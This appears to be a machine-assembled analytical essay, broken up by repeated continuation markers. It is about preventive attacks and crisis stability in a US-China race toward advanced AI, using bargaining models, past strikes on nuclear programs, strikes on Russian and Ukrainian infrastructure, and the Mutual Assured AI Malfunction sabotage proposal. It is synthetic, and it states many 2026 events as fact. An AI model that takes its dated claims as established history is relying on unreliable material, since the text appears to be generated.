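Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but he doubts that it caused the war by itself, because they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

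Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds the same mechanism in civil wars, coups and wars between states. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by not fighting, so the speed of the shift matters as much as its size.

### A model of the decision to attack

The model below uses Fearon's rule for who sets the terms and Powell's cost of war. Two states contest a good worth 1 a year. The declining state would win a war with probability p this year and p − Δ in any later year. War permanently destroys a share d of the good, and the winner keeps the rest. The discount factor, δ, is what a benefit of 1 next year is worth today.

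If the declining state fights now, it can expect p(1 − d) a year. If it waits, the most it can hope for this year is the whole good, worth 1. From next year the rising state sets the terms and offers just enough to prevent a war, which is (p − Δ)(1 − d) a year. Adding up both streams and comparing them shows that the declining state attacks if:

**(1 − d)[p(1 − δ) + δΔ] > 1 − δ**

In one example, a state has a 50% chance of winning a war now (p = 0.5), war would destroy 20% of the good (d = 0.2), and the discount factor is 0.9 (δ = 0.9). Fighting now brings the state 0.4 a year, for a discounted total of 4. If its chance of winning would fall to 30%, waiting brings 1 this year and 0.24 a year afterwards, for a discounted total of 3.16, so it attacks. If its chance would fall only to 45%, waiting is worth 4.24, so it stays at peace. The state attacks if its chance would fall by more than about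 8 percentage points, or by more than about 22 points if war would destroy 60% of the good.

The prospect of such a destructive war does not rule out an attack, because it also weakens the declining state's threat to fight later. The rising state can therefore offer it less in future bargaining.

This result depends heavily on who sets the terms after the shift. In Powell's version, the declining state still makes the offers, so it keeps everything the two sides save by avoiding war. This makes peace much more attractive to that state.

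| Share of the good that war destroys | Drop that triggers an attack if the rising state sets later terms | Drop that triggers an attack if the declining state sets them |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 0.22 | No drop is large enough |

A country facing a superintelligent rival would probably expect the rival to set the terms, so the more dangerous column is likely the more relevant one. But a nuclear war might destroy nearly everything the two sides were fighting over. With these figures, the declining state never attacks in either version if war would destroy more than 80% of the contested good, even if waiting would reduce its chance of winning to zero.

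A slower shift also removes the motive to attack. In the 20% case, a drop of 0.2 in one year leads to war, but four yearly drops of 0.05 do not, because each year the rising state can compensate its rival for that year's loss. An AI advantage that took a decade to spread through the economy and the armed forces would therefore be less dangerous than an equal advantage gained in a year.

The model's results depend on the assumption that both governments know how far the balance will shift and when. Nobody knows either of these things about AI, so leaders would have to act on a guess.

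### When a strike only buys time

The model is also based on the assumption that the winner of a war keeps its gains permanently. Bombing data centers would achieve much less, because the rival could start rebuilding the next day.

In the example, the declining state gets 0.4 a year before the shift and 0.24 afterwards. Preventing the shift permanently would save it 0.16 a year from next year onward, which is worth 1.44 today. A strike that delays the shift by one year saves only that year's 0.16, which is worth 0.144 today, a tenth as much. A delay of n years is worth 1 − δⁿ times as much as permanent prevention, so a five-year delay would bring only about 41% of the benefit.

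The attacker must weigh the benefit of an attack against retaliation, lost trade and the risk of a larger war. It could strike again whenever the rival rebuilt, but it would face all three each time, and the rival would have had time to disperse and defend its sites.

A short delay could be worth much more in a very close race. If the attacker is three months behind, delaying its rival by six months would put it ahead. That lead matters far more if the first country to build superintelligence can keep its advantage than if others can soon catch up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that, according to some writers, espionage could make any such advantage short-lived. The argument for a preventive strike is therefore strongest when the race is close and the winner's lead would last. But in a close race, the attacker would also have competent rivals that could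 strike its sites.

### Which beliefs make an attack more likely

The most detailed study of this risk is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025). Burdette and Demelash examine what would lead a government to use force over AGI, meaning AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes their four variables in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*.

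The first factor in a decision to attack is the expected shift in power. Leaders have more reason to attack if they think AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to come fast and the first country to stay ahead. They have less reason if they expect AI to spread slowly, because a country that is behind would have time to catch up.

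The second variable is how well an attack would work. Leaders can choose among sabotage, a limited strike and a full war, and each would delay the rival by a different amount.

The third factor is the military losses, diplomatic damage and danger of escalation that an attack would bring. The danger of escalation is far greater if the rival has nuclear weapons.

The fourth is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes extreme demands the rival might make once it is stronger, even if it never attacks. A government that expects war anyway may prefer to fight early, but it has little reason to fight if it expects a tolerable peace.

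Burdette and Demelash apply the framework to three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They find an attack more likely when a state already has AGI and wants to remain the only state with it than when it is trying to keep a rival from getting AGI first. The RAND Corporation, an American research organization, later published a revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, with the same two findings.

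The second finding makes sense given their variables. A country that already had AGI would know what it could do, and could use it to make an attack more effective and retaliation less harmful, while a country that was behind would be risking an attack based on a forecast. Still, one encouraging precedent is that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its nuclear monopoly, which lasted from 1945 to 1949.

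Clark concludes from the study that governments need to understand how powerful AI may become, but that the leaders most convinced of its power will also see the strongest case for an attack. Keeping leaders ignorant would be a poor remedy, because they could then miss other dangers and learn about AI's power suddenly, in a crisis.

Uncertainty about how large or how close the danger is might make the pressure to act especially strong, but it might also discourage leaders from running great risks, according to the abstract reposted as RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*.

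### Would AI really overturn the balance of power?

Several specialists think that AGI would not bring the decisive advantage that could justify a preventive war. In an essay in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that AGI would not let a state destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in one blow, or build a perfect defense against them. The attacker could not test such a complex operation in advance, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems off outside networks. If so, a country that lost the AI race could still deter an invasion.

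Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* similarly argues that AGI would face many of the obstacles that already make it hard to defeat a great power quickly and decisively in conventional war. If policymakers accept this, it says, they should have little reason for preventive attacks.

In the same collection as Fearon, Karl Mueller points out that leaders will act on their beliefs about AI, whether or not those beliefs are true. A government could attack because it wrongly thought its nuclear deterrent was about to become useless. Another contributor, Miles Brundage, warns that such a government might feel compelled to attack.

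*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives two reasons to think leaders would hold back from a preventive attack. They may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they would hesitate to attack a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. The first reason is getting weaker. Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, and that it was on the agenda again when Xi Jinping visited the White House in September. The second reason is much stronger, because even a leader who takes AI very seriously has to consider nuclear retaliation.

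Delaney expects China to follow American AI development closely and to form a fairly accurate view of its dangers, partly because American projects probably can't keep their technical progress secret. But Delaney adds that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States doubt that today's large language models can grow into superintelligence. That doubt gives China less reason to attack while it lasts, but it could also cause China to become alarmed late and suddenly.

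Sarah Kreps argues in the collection that the long, uncertain period before AGI is the most dangerous because states will misjudge each other's progress, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage counters that speed leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. The model partly supports both views. Openness helps governments avoid attacking over an imagined shift in power, but if the shift is real, a faster one gives the declining side a stronger reason to fight.

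### What happened to the nuclear programs of Iraq, China and Iran

Governments have faced a similar decision over nuclear weapons. In 1981 Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which it saw as Iraq's route to plutonium for a bomb. Iraq then began a larger, secret effort to enrich uranium, which it could do in scattered buildings that were harder to recognize. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues from Iraqi sources that Iraq's leaders were only loosely committed to a weapons program until the attack made them start one in earnest.

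After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had hidden a nuclear program much bigger than the American-led coalition had known about when it chose its bombing targets. Defenders of the Osirak attack reply that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The strike may have closed one route to a bomb while making Iraq more determined to find another.

The United States considered attacking China's nuclear program and decided against it. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the program or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers recommended against an unprovoked American attack, and China tested its first bomb on October 16.

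China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons, so the United States held back for other reasons. A State Department study that year concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political damage and military risks of an attack, and that an attack would delay the bomb by a few years at best. American intelligence analysts were also wrong about the bomb's timing and material. In August they thought a test that year was unlikely, and they expected the first bomb to use plutonium. It used uranium from a different plant, which an attack on the suspected plutonium reactor would have left intact.

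In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear program, and the United States joined on June 22 by striking Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iran had built the Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain, so American aircraft used their heaviest conventional bombs against it. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the attacks had delayed the program by a few months, while the Pentagon's estimate in July was one to two years.

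Even if the longer estimate was right, Iran's enriched uranium remained a large problem. Before the attacks Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, close to the level for weapons. After the attacks it suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer confirm where the material was. The strikes had destroyed equipment but made the rest of the program harder to follow. The United States and Israel bombed Iran again less than a year later.

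These cases suggest that a preventive strike on an AI program would work best against a few large sites that the rival could not replace. AI data centers are easier to find than hidden enrichment plants, but an attack could push AI work into smaller, better-hidden or underground sites under military control. The attack might also persuade Chinese officials who doubted the importance of AGI that the United States considered it worth a war.

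None of the three countries had nuclear weapons when another state attacked its nuclear program or considered doing so. The United States and China both have them. The precedents therefore probably make an attack on AI look more likely than it is, since Israel in 1981 and the United States in 2025 took much smaller risks than the United States or China would take by attacking the other.

### The argument over strikes on Chinese data centers

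The idea reached a wider public in 2026 through *Superpowers and AGI*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its author, Jacob Stokes, is a former White House official. News accounts and online summaries presented the report as a proposal to bomb Chinese data centers, but its summary and recommendations are more cautious.

The report covers a hypothetical in which AGI is close or already exists. It describes how American and Chinese choices would change in four phases: while both countries pursue AGI, when one is about to build it, when only one has it, and when both do. Stokes argues that the first country with AGI wouldn't automatically dominate, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power, and some uses might prove too expensive or fail. Stokes thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority in Chinese policy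 but doesn't guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley.

None of the report's nine recommendations is for a military strike. The closest is for the United States to hold a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The report also recommends that the United States prepare to steal or copy the technology if China gets it first, and that it open diplomatic channels on AI with China and American allies.

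Stokes was more explicit at an online event around the time of publication, saying that American agencies, including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency, should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. The measures under discussion included state-backed espionage and military strikes on Chinese data centers. Stokes said conventional weapons could destroy a data center, but warned that bombing one would cross a major threshold in relations between the two countries.

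Some later accounts dropped this distinction. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) is an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards. Its AI-generated description says that the report itself suggested strikes and that critics widely called the recommendation reckless. A proposal for an exercise to study whether and when to intervene is much weaker, because the exercise could conclude that every kind of strike would be a mistake.

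Even so, Chinese planners might not find the distinction reassuring. If they learned that the Pentagon was collecting the intelligence it would need for an attack, they would have reason to disperse their data centers and prepare to retaliate. A secret exercise would alarm them less unless it leaked, but American officials could not use it to explain their intentions.

A government would also struggle to recognize the right moment to attack. The report warns that AGI may not arrive suddenly or observably, and recommends better ways to track the resources and performance of leading AI systems. The United States misjudged China's first bomb even though its analysts were looking for known materials and a visible test. AGI could be harder to detect, because a model that crossed an important threshold might look no different from outside the data center.

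Mazarr proposes that rivals rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threatening to attack each other's AI projects. The proposal is partly a response to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal for deterrence by sabotage. Mazarr starts from the view that governments can reduce the fear that motivates preventive attacks.

### Whether restraint by the leader could remove the motive

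If a declining state attacks because it can't trust its rival's promises, a credible promise would remove its reason to attack. In the earlier example, where the declining state's chance of winning would fall from 50% to 30%, the rising state could prevent the attack by guaranteeing its rival a third of the contested good each year instead of 24%. But it is difficult to make such a guarantee credible. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) likewise considers preventive war especially plausible if a country cannot credibly commit to not using AGI for domination.

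In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States might show that it has decided not to threaten the survival of other countries, even if AI made that easy. They argue that this restraint would serve American interests because a war with a near-equal power would be terrible even if the United States won. They compare it to times in the Cold War when the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war.

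They identify two obstacles. First, a penalty large enough to restrain a country today may seem trivial once AI has made that country far richer and stronger. A government with bad intentions could agree to the penalty, wait until it had overwhelming power and then break its promise. Second, intentions change when elections replace leaders, and great power may change the aims of those who stay. China could completely believe an American president's promise and still worry about the next president.

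Public promises are weak evidence of American intentions. A president who breaks a pledge normally loses credibility at home and abroad, but American voters might not punish a broken promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit. Other countries usually punish such behavior in later dealings, but a dominant United States might no longer need their cooperation.

Patell and Guest think that measures limiting what the United States could do would be more convincing. They discuss writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, using hardware to keep models from having certain capabilities, and changing the government's rules for its own use of AI. More speculative ideas include holding something valuable in escrow and building systems that automatically degrade. Each measure would have to be visible to China and hard to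 reverse. For instance, a rule about a model's behavior would do little to reassure China if the government could secretly train another model without it.

They concede that these measures would probably not fully reassure a rival that was certain the United States would soon have overwhelming power and wanted to use it. Most rivals will be less certain. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50% chance that AI can give any country such power, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 20% chance that it would then threaten China's survival. The combined risk to China's survival is 5%. If American restraint cut the 20% to 10%, the combined risk would fall to 2.5%, which might make war look like the worse gamble.

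The American assurance of restraint would not have to be permanent. China might expect to catch up in AI within a few years or find another way to protect itself, and it would have to trust the assurance only until then.

Fearon's work suggests a more direct remedy, in which a rising state gives up or limits the sources of its new strength. The state may gain from this because it avoids an attack. For the same reason, European powers that gained territory were sometimes expected to let their rivals make compensating gains. A country leading in AI could share some of its technology or slow its own development so that the balance of power shifts gradually. Patell and Guest treat such steps as alternatives to restraint, in which the leader promises not to abuse overwhelming power, because the steps prevent that power from arising. A rival would find them easier to believe than a promise, but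 the leader would have to give up part of its lead without knowing whether the rival would do the same.

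## Whether exposed infrastructure invites a first strike or restrains both sides

A government may attack because it believes its rival is about to strike, even if neither side wants a war. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first when war seems likely. Exposed data centers, chip factories and power grids could weaken it by giving each side something to destroy before the other acts. They could also strengthen it, because a government whose own sites are exposed has a lot to lose from retaliation.

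### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

American strategists worked out the theory in the 1950s, when they feared that Soviet bombers might destroy American ones on the ground. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot for fear that the other is about to, and each knows that the other has the same fear.

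Schelling wanted to know whether such fears would reinforce each other until even rational players attacked. In the simplest version of the model, they do not, and each side has a known chance of attacking by mistake or irrationally. If that chance is high enough to make one side strike first, both strike; otherwise, both hold back. In one example, both hold back if each side has a 20% chance of attacking irrationally, but both strike if each has an 80% chance.

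Each side's fear of attack increases the other's if both rely on imperfect warning systems. A frightened government will act on weaker evidence, so it is less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to respond to a false alarm. This puts its rival in more danger, and the rival may lower its own standard of evidence too. A sudden outage at a data center that serves a military headquarters could be one such false alarm.

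Albert Wohlstetter argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that a large arsenal does not deter an enemy unless enough of it would still work after a surprise attack. The weapons have to survive, leaders have to decide to retaliate and send the order, and the weapons have to get through the enemy's defenses and destroy their targets. A journalist had suggested that ten bombers with hydrogen bombs would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter calculated that a bomber in a strong shelter would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving an attack by those missiles.

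### Hostages and military targets

Rulers once handed over hostages to guarantee their promises. Schelling saw nuclear deterrence as a modern version of this, in which each country can kill the other's people without first capturing them. If either country attacks, it puts its own people at risk.

Strategists distinguish counterforce attacks, which target what the enemy uses to fight, from countervalue attacks, which target what the enemy values. In June 1962, US defense secretary Robert McNamara proposed targeting Soviet forces and sparing Soviet cities, to give the Soviet Union a reason to spare American cities. Isegoria's *We are dealing with a process that is inherently frantic* (2026), a blog post, quotes Thomas Schelling's later explanation that living cities were useful as hostages. An attacker that has destroyed a city can no longer influence anyone by threatening to destroy it.

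A target gives both sides a reason to strike first if destroying it would weaken the enemy's ability to strike back, since the side that waits may lose its means of responding. Otherwise, the target is a hostage, and attacking it gives the attacker no protection from retaliation.

Schelling argued that a weapon that can only kill civilians is less dangerous in a crisis than one that can destroy missiles, because its owner gains nothing by using it early. By the same reasoning, the ability to wreck a rival's commercial data centers would be less destabilizing than the ability to wreck the few that help run its air defenses.

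### Which AI sites are hostages

| Target | Would its loss weaken the enemy's ability to strike back? | Main role in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Data center with only civilian customers | No | Hostage |
| AI training campus | Not within weeks, perhaps after years | Hostage, though a rival may want to attack it preventively |
| Data center used for targeting, cyber operations or command | Yes, unless other sites can take over | Reason to strike first |
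| Leading-edge fab | Not for months | Hostage |
| Public power grid | Only slightly, if military bases have their own generators | Hostage |

Data centers could help with several of the steps that Wohlstetter listed. Commanders may use them to gather information and send orders, analysts to choose targets, and hackers to disable an enemy's defenses. The more an army depends on a data center for this work, the stronger the enemy's reason to destroy it early.

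The extent of this dependence in 2026 is only partly public. The American military has had cloud contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle since 2022, besides its intelligence work with Claude on AWS. The contracts are together worth up to $9 billion and cover classified work and support for troops in the field, but they do not show how well the troops could fight if the cloud failed. Nobody has shown publicly that either American or Chinese nuclear retaliation depends on a commercial data center.

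The war in Ukraine offers some evidence. Russia said it was attacking data centers to disrupt military communications. A Ukrainian lawmaker who oversees government communications said the authorities had seen no evidence of such damage, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026). Ukrainian officials would have reason to hide it, but within weeks Ukraine struck five Russian data centers, so it could still retaliate.

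This could change as armies use more AI. Clancy and Naugle compare AI with air power, which depends on airfields and aircraft carriers that an enemy can attack. In their model, a country that feels threatened by a rival's AI may try to cut off the rival's chips, electricity, water or skilled workers. If AI becomes as important to fighting as aircraft are, its data centers will be counterforce targets just as airfields are.

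Jim Mitre of RAND warned a Senate committee in 2025 of a more extreme possibility, that AGI might enable a "splendid first cyber strike" that leaves the victim unable to retaliate with a cyberattack of its own (Washington Times, 2025). A data center running such a system would be a very tempting target. But the victim might still have its missiles, so even a perfect cyberattack would not make the attacker safe.

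Spreading military work over many sites makes a disarming attack harder. Suppose an army needs ten working data centers, and each enemy missile has an even chance of destroying one. If the army has 20 suitable sites, the enemy needs about 20 missiles, one per site, to reduce them to ten. If it has 40, the enemy needs about 80, or two per site. Schelling found the same pattern for missiles aimed at other missiles and concluded that large, equal arsenals could be more stable than small ones.

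### A game with two anxious governments

A simple game shows how the value of a first strike affects the danger. Two governments must each decide whether to hold back or strike without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the value of each outcome to one government, and the other faces the same choice.

| | The rival holds back | The rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **The government holds back** | 10 | 2 |
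| **The government strikes** | A | 3 |

Peace is worth 10 to each government. If both strike, each gets 3, and a government that holds back while its rival strikes gets 2. A government that strikes a rival that would have held back gets A, which is lower than 10 if even a successful attack is worse than peace.

Let p be the probability that the rival will strike. Holding back is worth 10 − 8p on average, and striking is worth A − (A − 3)p. The government therefore does better by striking if:

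**p > (10 − A) / (11 − A)**

With A = 6, a government strikes only if it thinks the probability that its rival will strike is above 0.8. With A = 9, the threshold is 0.5. Both governments still prefer peace in the second case, but either might attack if it thinks the other is even slightly more likely than not to strike.

Schelling derived the same kind of rule by comparing two mistakes. A government that strikes a peaceful rival gets A instead of the 10 it would have got by holding back, so it loses 10 − A. One that holds back while its rival attacks gets 2 instead of the 3 it would have got by attacking too, so it loses only 1. Changing the 2 shows how much the rule depends on whether a first strike disarms its victim.

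| What happens to a government that is struck first | Threshold if A = 6 | Threshold if A = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| It does slightly worse than if both had struck (2) | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| It can barely strike back (0) | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| It does just as well as if both had struck (3) | Never strikes | Never strikes |

The last row describes a pure hostage, whose destruction would leave the government just as able to retaliate. That government has no reason to strike out of fear, however likely an attack is. The middle row describes data centers that an army depends on. Disarming the victim would probably also raise A, because the attacker would suffer less retaliation, so the threshold in a real crisis could fall from 0.80 to 0.25.

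The danger also rises if one side expects to fall behind, because a motive for preventive attack can make a false alarm more dangerous. If peace is worth only 7 to that government, its threshold with A = 6 drops from 0.8 to 0.5.

Leaders do not know these values, and they may not agree on what counts as a strike. One government might bomb a data center as a warning, believing that only civilians use it. If the other government used the site for air defense, it could mistake the bombing for the start of a disarming attack.

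### RAND's model of the AI race

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, models the race to AGI as a series of games between the United States and China. The first is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does. In this game, both countries sabotage each other, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

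Root then adds the "wonder weapons" an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated rounds of play, and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Each makes the competition and the instability worse. The final version includes the accumulated risks of misuse, of AI that does not do what its makers intended, and of dangerous AI spreading to more countries. These risks may give the two countries reason to cooperate on preventing that spread.

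Repeated play rarely makes matters worse. It often helps players cooperate, because a player who cheats now can expect punishment later. The threat of punishment no longer deters cheating if one breakthrough could leave the loser unable to punish anyone.

The first result depends largely on the starting assumption. If A is above 10, the game with two anxious governments is a prisoner's dilemma. Each government then prefers striking to peace even when it feels safe, so reassuring it would achieve nothing. If A is below 10, the game is a stag hunt, in which each side will cooperate if it is confident that the other will. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, argues that nuclear deterrence is a stag hunt under certain assumptions, including that both sides can safely retaliate.

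*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the race to superintelligence similarly. It assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments care most about survival. A race would then risk a great-power war or a loss of control over the AI itself, so both countries should prefer that neither races. The paper calls this situation a trust dilemma.

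Root disagrees with Katzke and Futerman about what a government would do if it were certain that its rival had stopped. In Root's opening game, the government would press its advantage, while Katzke and Futerman think it should stop too. Root comes closer to their view after adding the wider dangers of AI, so leaders' beliefs about those dangers may matter more than the number of exposed sites.

### Reprisals between Russia and Ukraine

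Most of the data centers and power plants that Russia and Ukraine have attacked were hostages in Schelling's sense, because hitting them hurt the other country but left it able to retaliate. The attacks suggest that mutual exposure does not reliably produce restraint.

Russia began its campaign against Kyiv's data centers in September 2026, even though Yandex's sites were within range of Ukrainian drones. Ukraine retaliated in October, but Russia kept attacking Ukrainian data centers even after losing several of its own sites.

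When Russia attacked data centers, it may have underestimated how far Ukraine could strike, or its leaders may have cared little about outages at Yandex. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group quoted by The New Voice of Ukraine, thinks Russia attacked them because its ground offensives had failed and it was looking for other ways to win. A government in that position may accept losses that would have deterred it before the war.

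In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling stresses that people respond to the expectation of further violence and must know what they can do to prevent it. A country already under attack every night has little reason to believe that restraint would spare its power plants. The war in Ukraine is therefore a hard test of whether infrastructure can serve as a hostage. It shows how little such hostages restrain governments that are already fighting, but it is weaker evidence about whether they could stop the United States and China from starting a war.

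### The energy truces of 2025 and 2026

A bargain seemed more likely over electricity and oil, because Russia and Ukraine could each hurt the other badly. Russia could black out Ukrainian cities, and Ukraine could set fire to the refineries that supply Russia with fuel and export income.

In March 2025 President Putin agreed, in a call with President Trump, to stop attacking energy infrastructure for 30 days. The Atlantic Council's *Trump’s energy sector ceasefire could be good news for Putin’s war machine* argues that the timing favored Russia, because Ukraine would soon need less heating as winter ended, while Russian refineries would be protected immediately. Each side soon accused the other of violations, and Russia let the pause lapse in April.

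A second pause followed peace talks on January 23 and 24, 2026, and was meant to last until the next round, according to Ukrinform's *Kremlin to present 'energy truce' as concession in future negotiations*. On February 2 Trump told reporters that Putin had agreed to it. FDD's *Russia Bombards Ukraine Ahead of Peace Talks, Ending Brief Energy Truce* (2026) reports that hours later Russia caused mass blackouts with its largest missile and drone attack of the year to that point.

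Russia may have given up nothing during that pause. *‘Energy truce’ could be preamble to Ukraine peace deal*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, points out that Russia usually waited five or six days between its largest attacks. The Institute for the Study of War thought that Russia used the time to stockpile missiles and attacked Ukrainian logistics instead, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Energy truce was tactical move, ISW explains*. Ukraine's damaged grid also had a major blackout during the truce, even without a new attack.

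Trump tried again in the autumn. RFE/RL's *Trump Says Russia, Ukraine Agree To Halt Strikes On Energy Targets* reports that he announced an agreement a day after criticizing Ukraine for hitting Russian refineries. According to Radio Svoboda, Ukraine wanted guarantees before giving up these attacks, which had become its way of pressuring Moscow. On October 11 Trump declared an "energy ceasefire" that neither country confirmed, and President Zelensky said he had not heard of it before.

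Ukraine stopped hitting refineries for a few days, though Russia disputes this. Russia struck six Ukrainian energy sites on October 12. The Queenslander's *Russia hits no energy targets in Ukraine after ‘truce’* (2026) reports that the Russian defense ministry mentioned no energy targets in its summary of the following night's attacks, but that nobody could tell whether this was deliberate. One missile landed just over a kilometer from a heating plant in Lviv. Ukraine resumed its refinery attacks on October 15.

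On November 3, hours after the United States announced new peace talks, Russia fired 17 ballistic missiles and nearly 300 drones at energy sites in ten Ukrainian regions, and Ukraine launched about 124 drones at a refinery in Yaroslavl (Cook 2026, *Ukraine and Russia bombard each other hours after peace talks agreed*). Russia attacked Ukrainian energy sites 128 times that week, by Ukraine's count, up from 76 in one week of October. Late that month the European Union was still calling for a winter energy ceasefire, according to UNITED24 Media's *Von der Leyen Says Russia Must Stop Strikes on Ukrainian Energy System*.

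The United States also had its own interests as mediator. Cook (2026) reports in *Russia and Ukraine keep ignoring Donald Trump* that Trump wanted Ukraine to stop hitting refineries because American fuel prices were high before the midterm elections. The Queenslander cites reports that American officials had threatened to cut off intelligence and weapons sales to Ukraine if the strikes on refineries continued, and describes a deal that lifted American sanctions on Russian diesel exports. Russia was therefore getting some of what it wanted without having to stop attacking Ukraine's grid.

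Atalan (2026), in *Is an Energy Truce Viable in the Ukraine War?*, argues that a truce can hold only with a short list of protected targets, independent satellite checks and proportionate responses to violations. The earlier pauses lacked these. A list would show whether a strike on a fuel depot or a railway substation broke the truce. Proportionate responses would let one side answer a single drone attack without abandoning the agreement.

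Even a well-designed truce might be short. CSIS's *What Would a Ceasefire in Ukraine Look Like?* finds that most ceasefires have minor failures within ten days and that larger ones tend to come after 65 to 193 days. Outside monitors usually reduce large-scale violence but not small clashes.

### The agreement between India and Pakistan

A narrower agreement has lasted much longer. In December 1988 India and Pakistan promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations, including reactors, enrichment plants and stores of radioactive material. Pakistan had feared an Indian attack on its enrichment plant at Kahuta, especially after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. The agreement took effect in 1991, and the two governments have exchanged lists of their sites, with coordinates, every January 1 since 1992.

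The promise survived the Kargil war of 1999 and the fighting of May 2025, when both countries attacked each other's air bases. India denied rumors that it had hit a nuclear site at Kirana Hills, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said no Pakistani nuclear facility had leaked radiation.

It is hard to say how much the agreement contributed to this restraint, because both governments had good reasons for restraint even without it. Bombing a reactor could have spread radiation over both countries, and bombing an enrichment plant would not have stopped either side from using the nuclear weapons it already had.

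An agreement to spare AI data centers would lack some of these advantages. A burning data center does not poison the attacker's own land, and the two sides might disagree about which sites qualify. Exchanging lists of sites would reveal little about large campuses, which satellites can already find. But either army could move its work into a protected data center, and the other would then have to choose between honoring the agreement and attacking a military target. A pact limited to sites with no military work would be easier to justify, though each side would need a way to check the other's sites.

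### Unequal losses, third countries and unknown attackers

Exposed infrastructure restrains both sides only if both have a lot to lose. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. If each country destroyed all of the other's AI data centers, the United States would lose far more and China would no longer be behind. A smaller exchange of strikes would favor the United States. If each side lost compute equal to half of China's total, China would keep half of its compute and the United States would keep about 93%.

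The victim can retaliate against a different kind of target. The United States could respond to the loss of a data center by attacking Chinese ports or fabs, but China might doubt that it would, because a wider attack would bring more retaliation. Iran had almost no AI industry to lose when it struck Amazon's sites in the Gulf. It was also already under American and Israeli attack, so its enemies had less left to threaten.

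Sites in third countries complicate the threat further. Amazon's damaged data centers were American-owned but served banks and customers in the UAE and Bahrain. An attacker might hope that Washington would not go to war over buildings abroad, and that the host country would be too weak to respond. In other cases the location may protect a site. *The Guardian* reported in 2025 that an Israeli intelligence unit stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands. Bombing those servers would have meant attacking a NATO member.

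Doubt about who attacked weakens the threat of retaliation most directly. Suppose an attacker would gain 4 from sabotaging a rival's data center and lose 10 if the victim retaliated. If the victim has a 30% chance of identifying the attacker and always retaliates when it does, the attacker's expected loss is only 3, so it expects a net gain from the sabotage.

Schelling cites Arthur Lee Burns's work on how a third country could use such doubt to provoke a war between two others. The two rivals could reduce this danger by letting each other inspect damaged sites before either retaliated. But Schelling warns that inspections can reveal where a country's forces are and when they are unready. A government would be least willing to open the data centers its armed forces depend on, where a misunderstood outage would be most dangerous.

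## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal for deterrence by sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal to use the vulnerability of AI sites as a deterrent. The United States and China would each keep the ability to sabotage the other's most advanced AI projects, so neither would try to build superintelligence alone. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published the idea in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, combines it with two more familiar policies, stopping dangerous AI from spreading and staying competitive.

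The paper predicts that great powers will sabotage any rival that comes close to superintelligence, and says the world is already approaching this situation. It recommends that governments accept the situation and make it safer. A reader can believe the prediction and still think the recommendation is dangerous.

The threatened measures form a ladder:

1. Spying on the rival's AI projects
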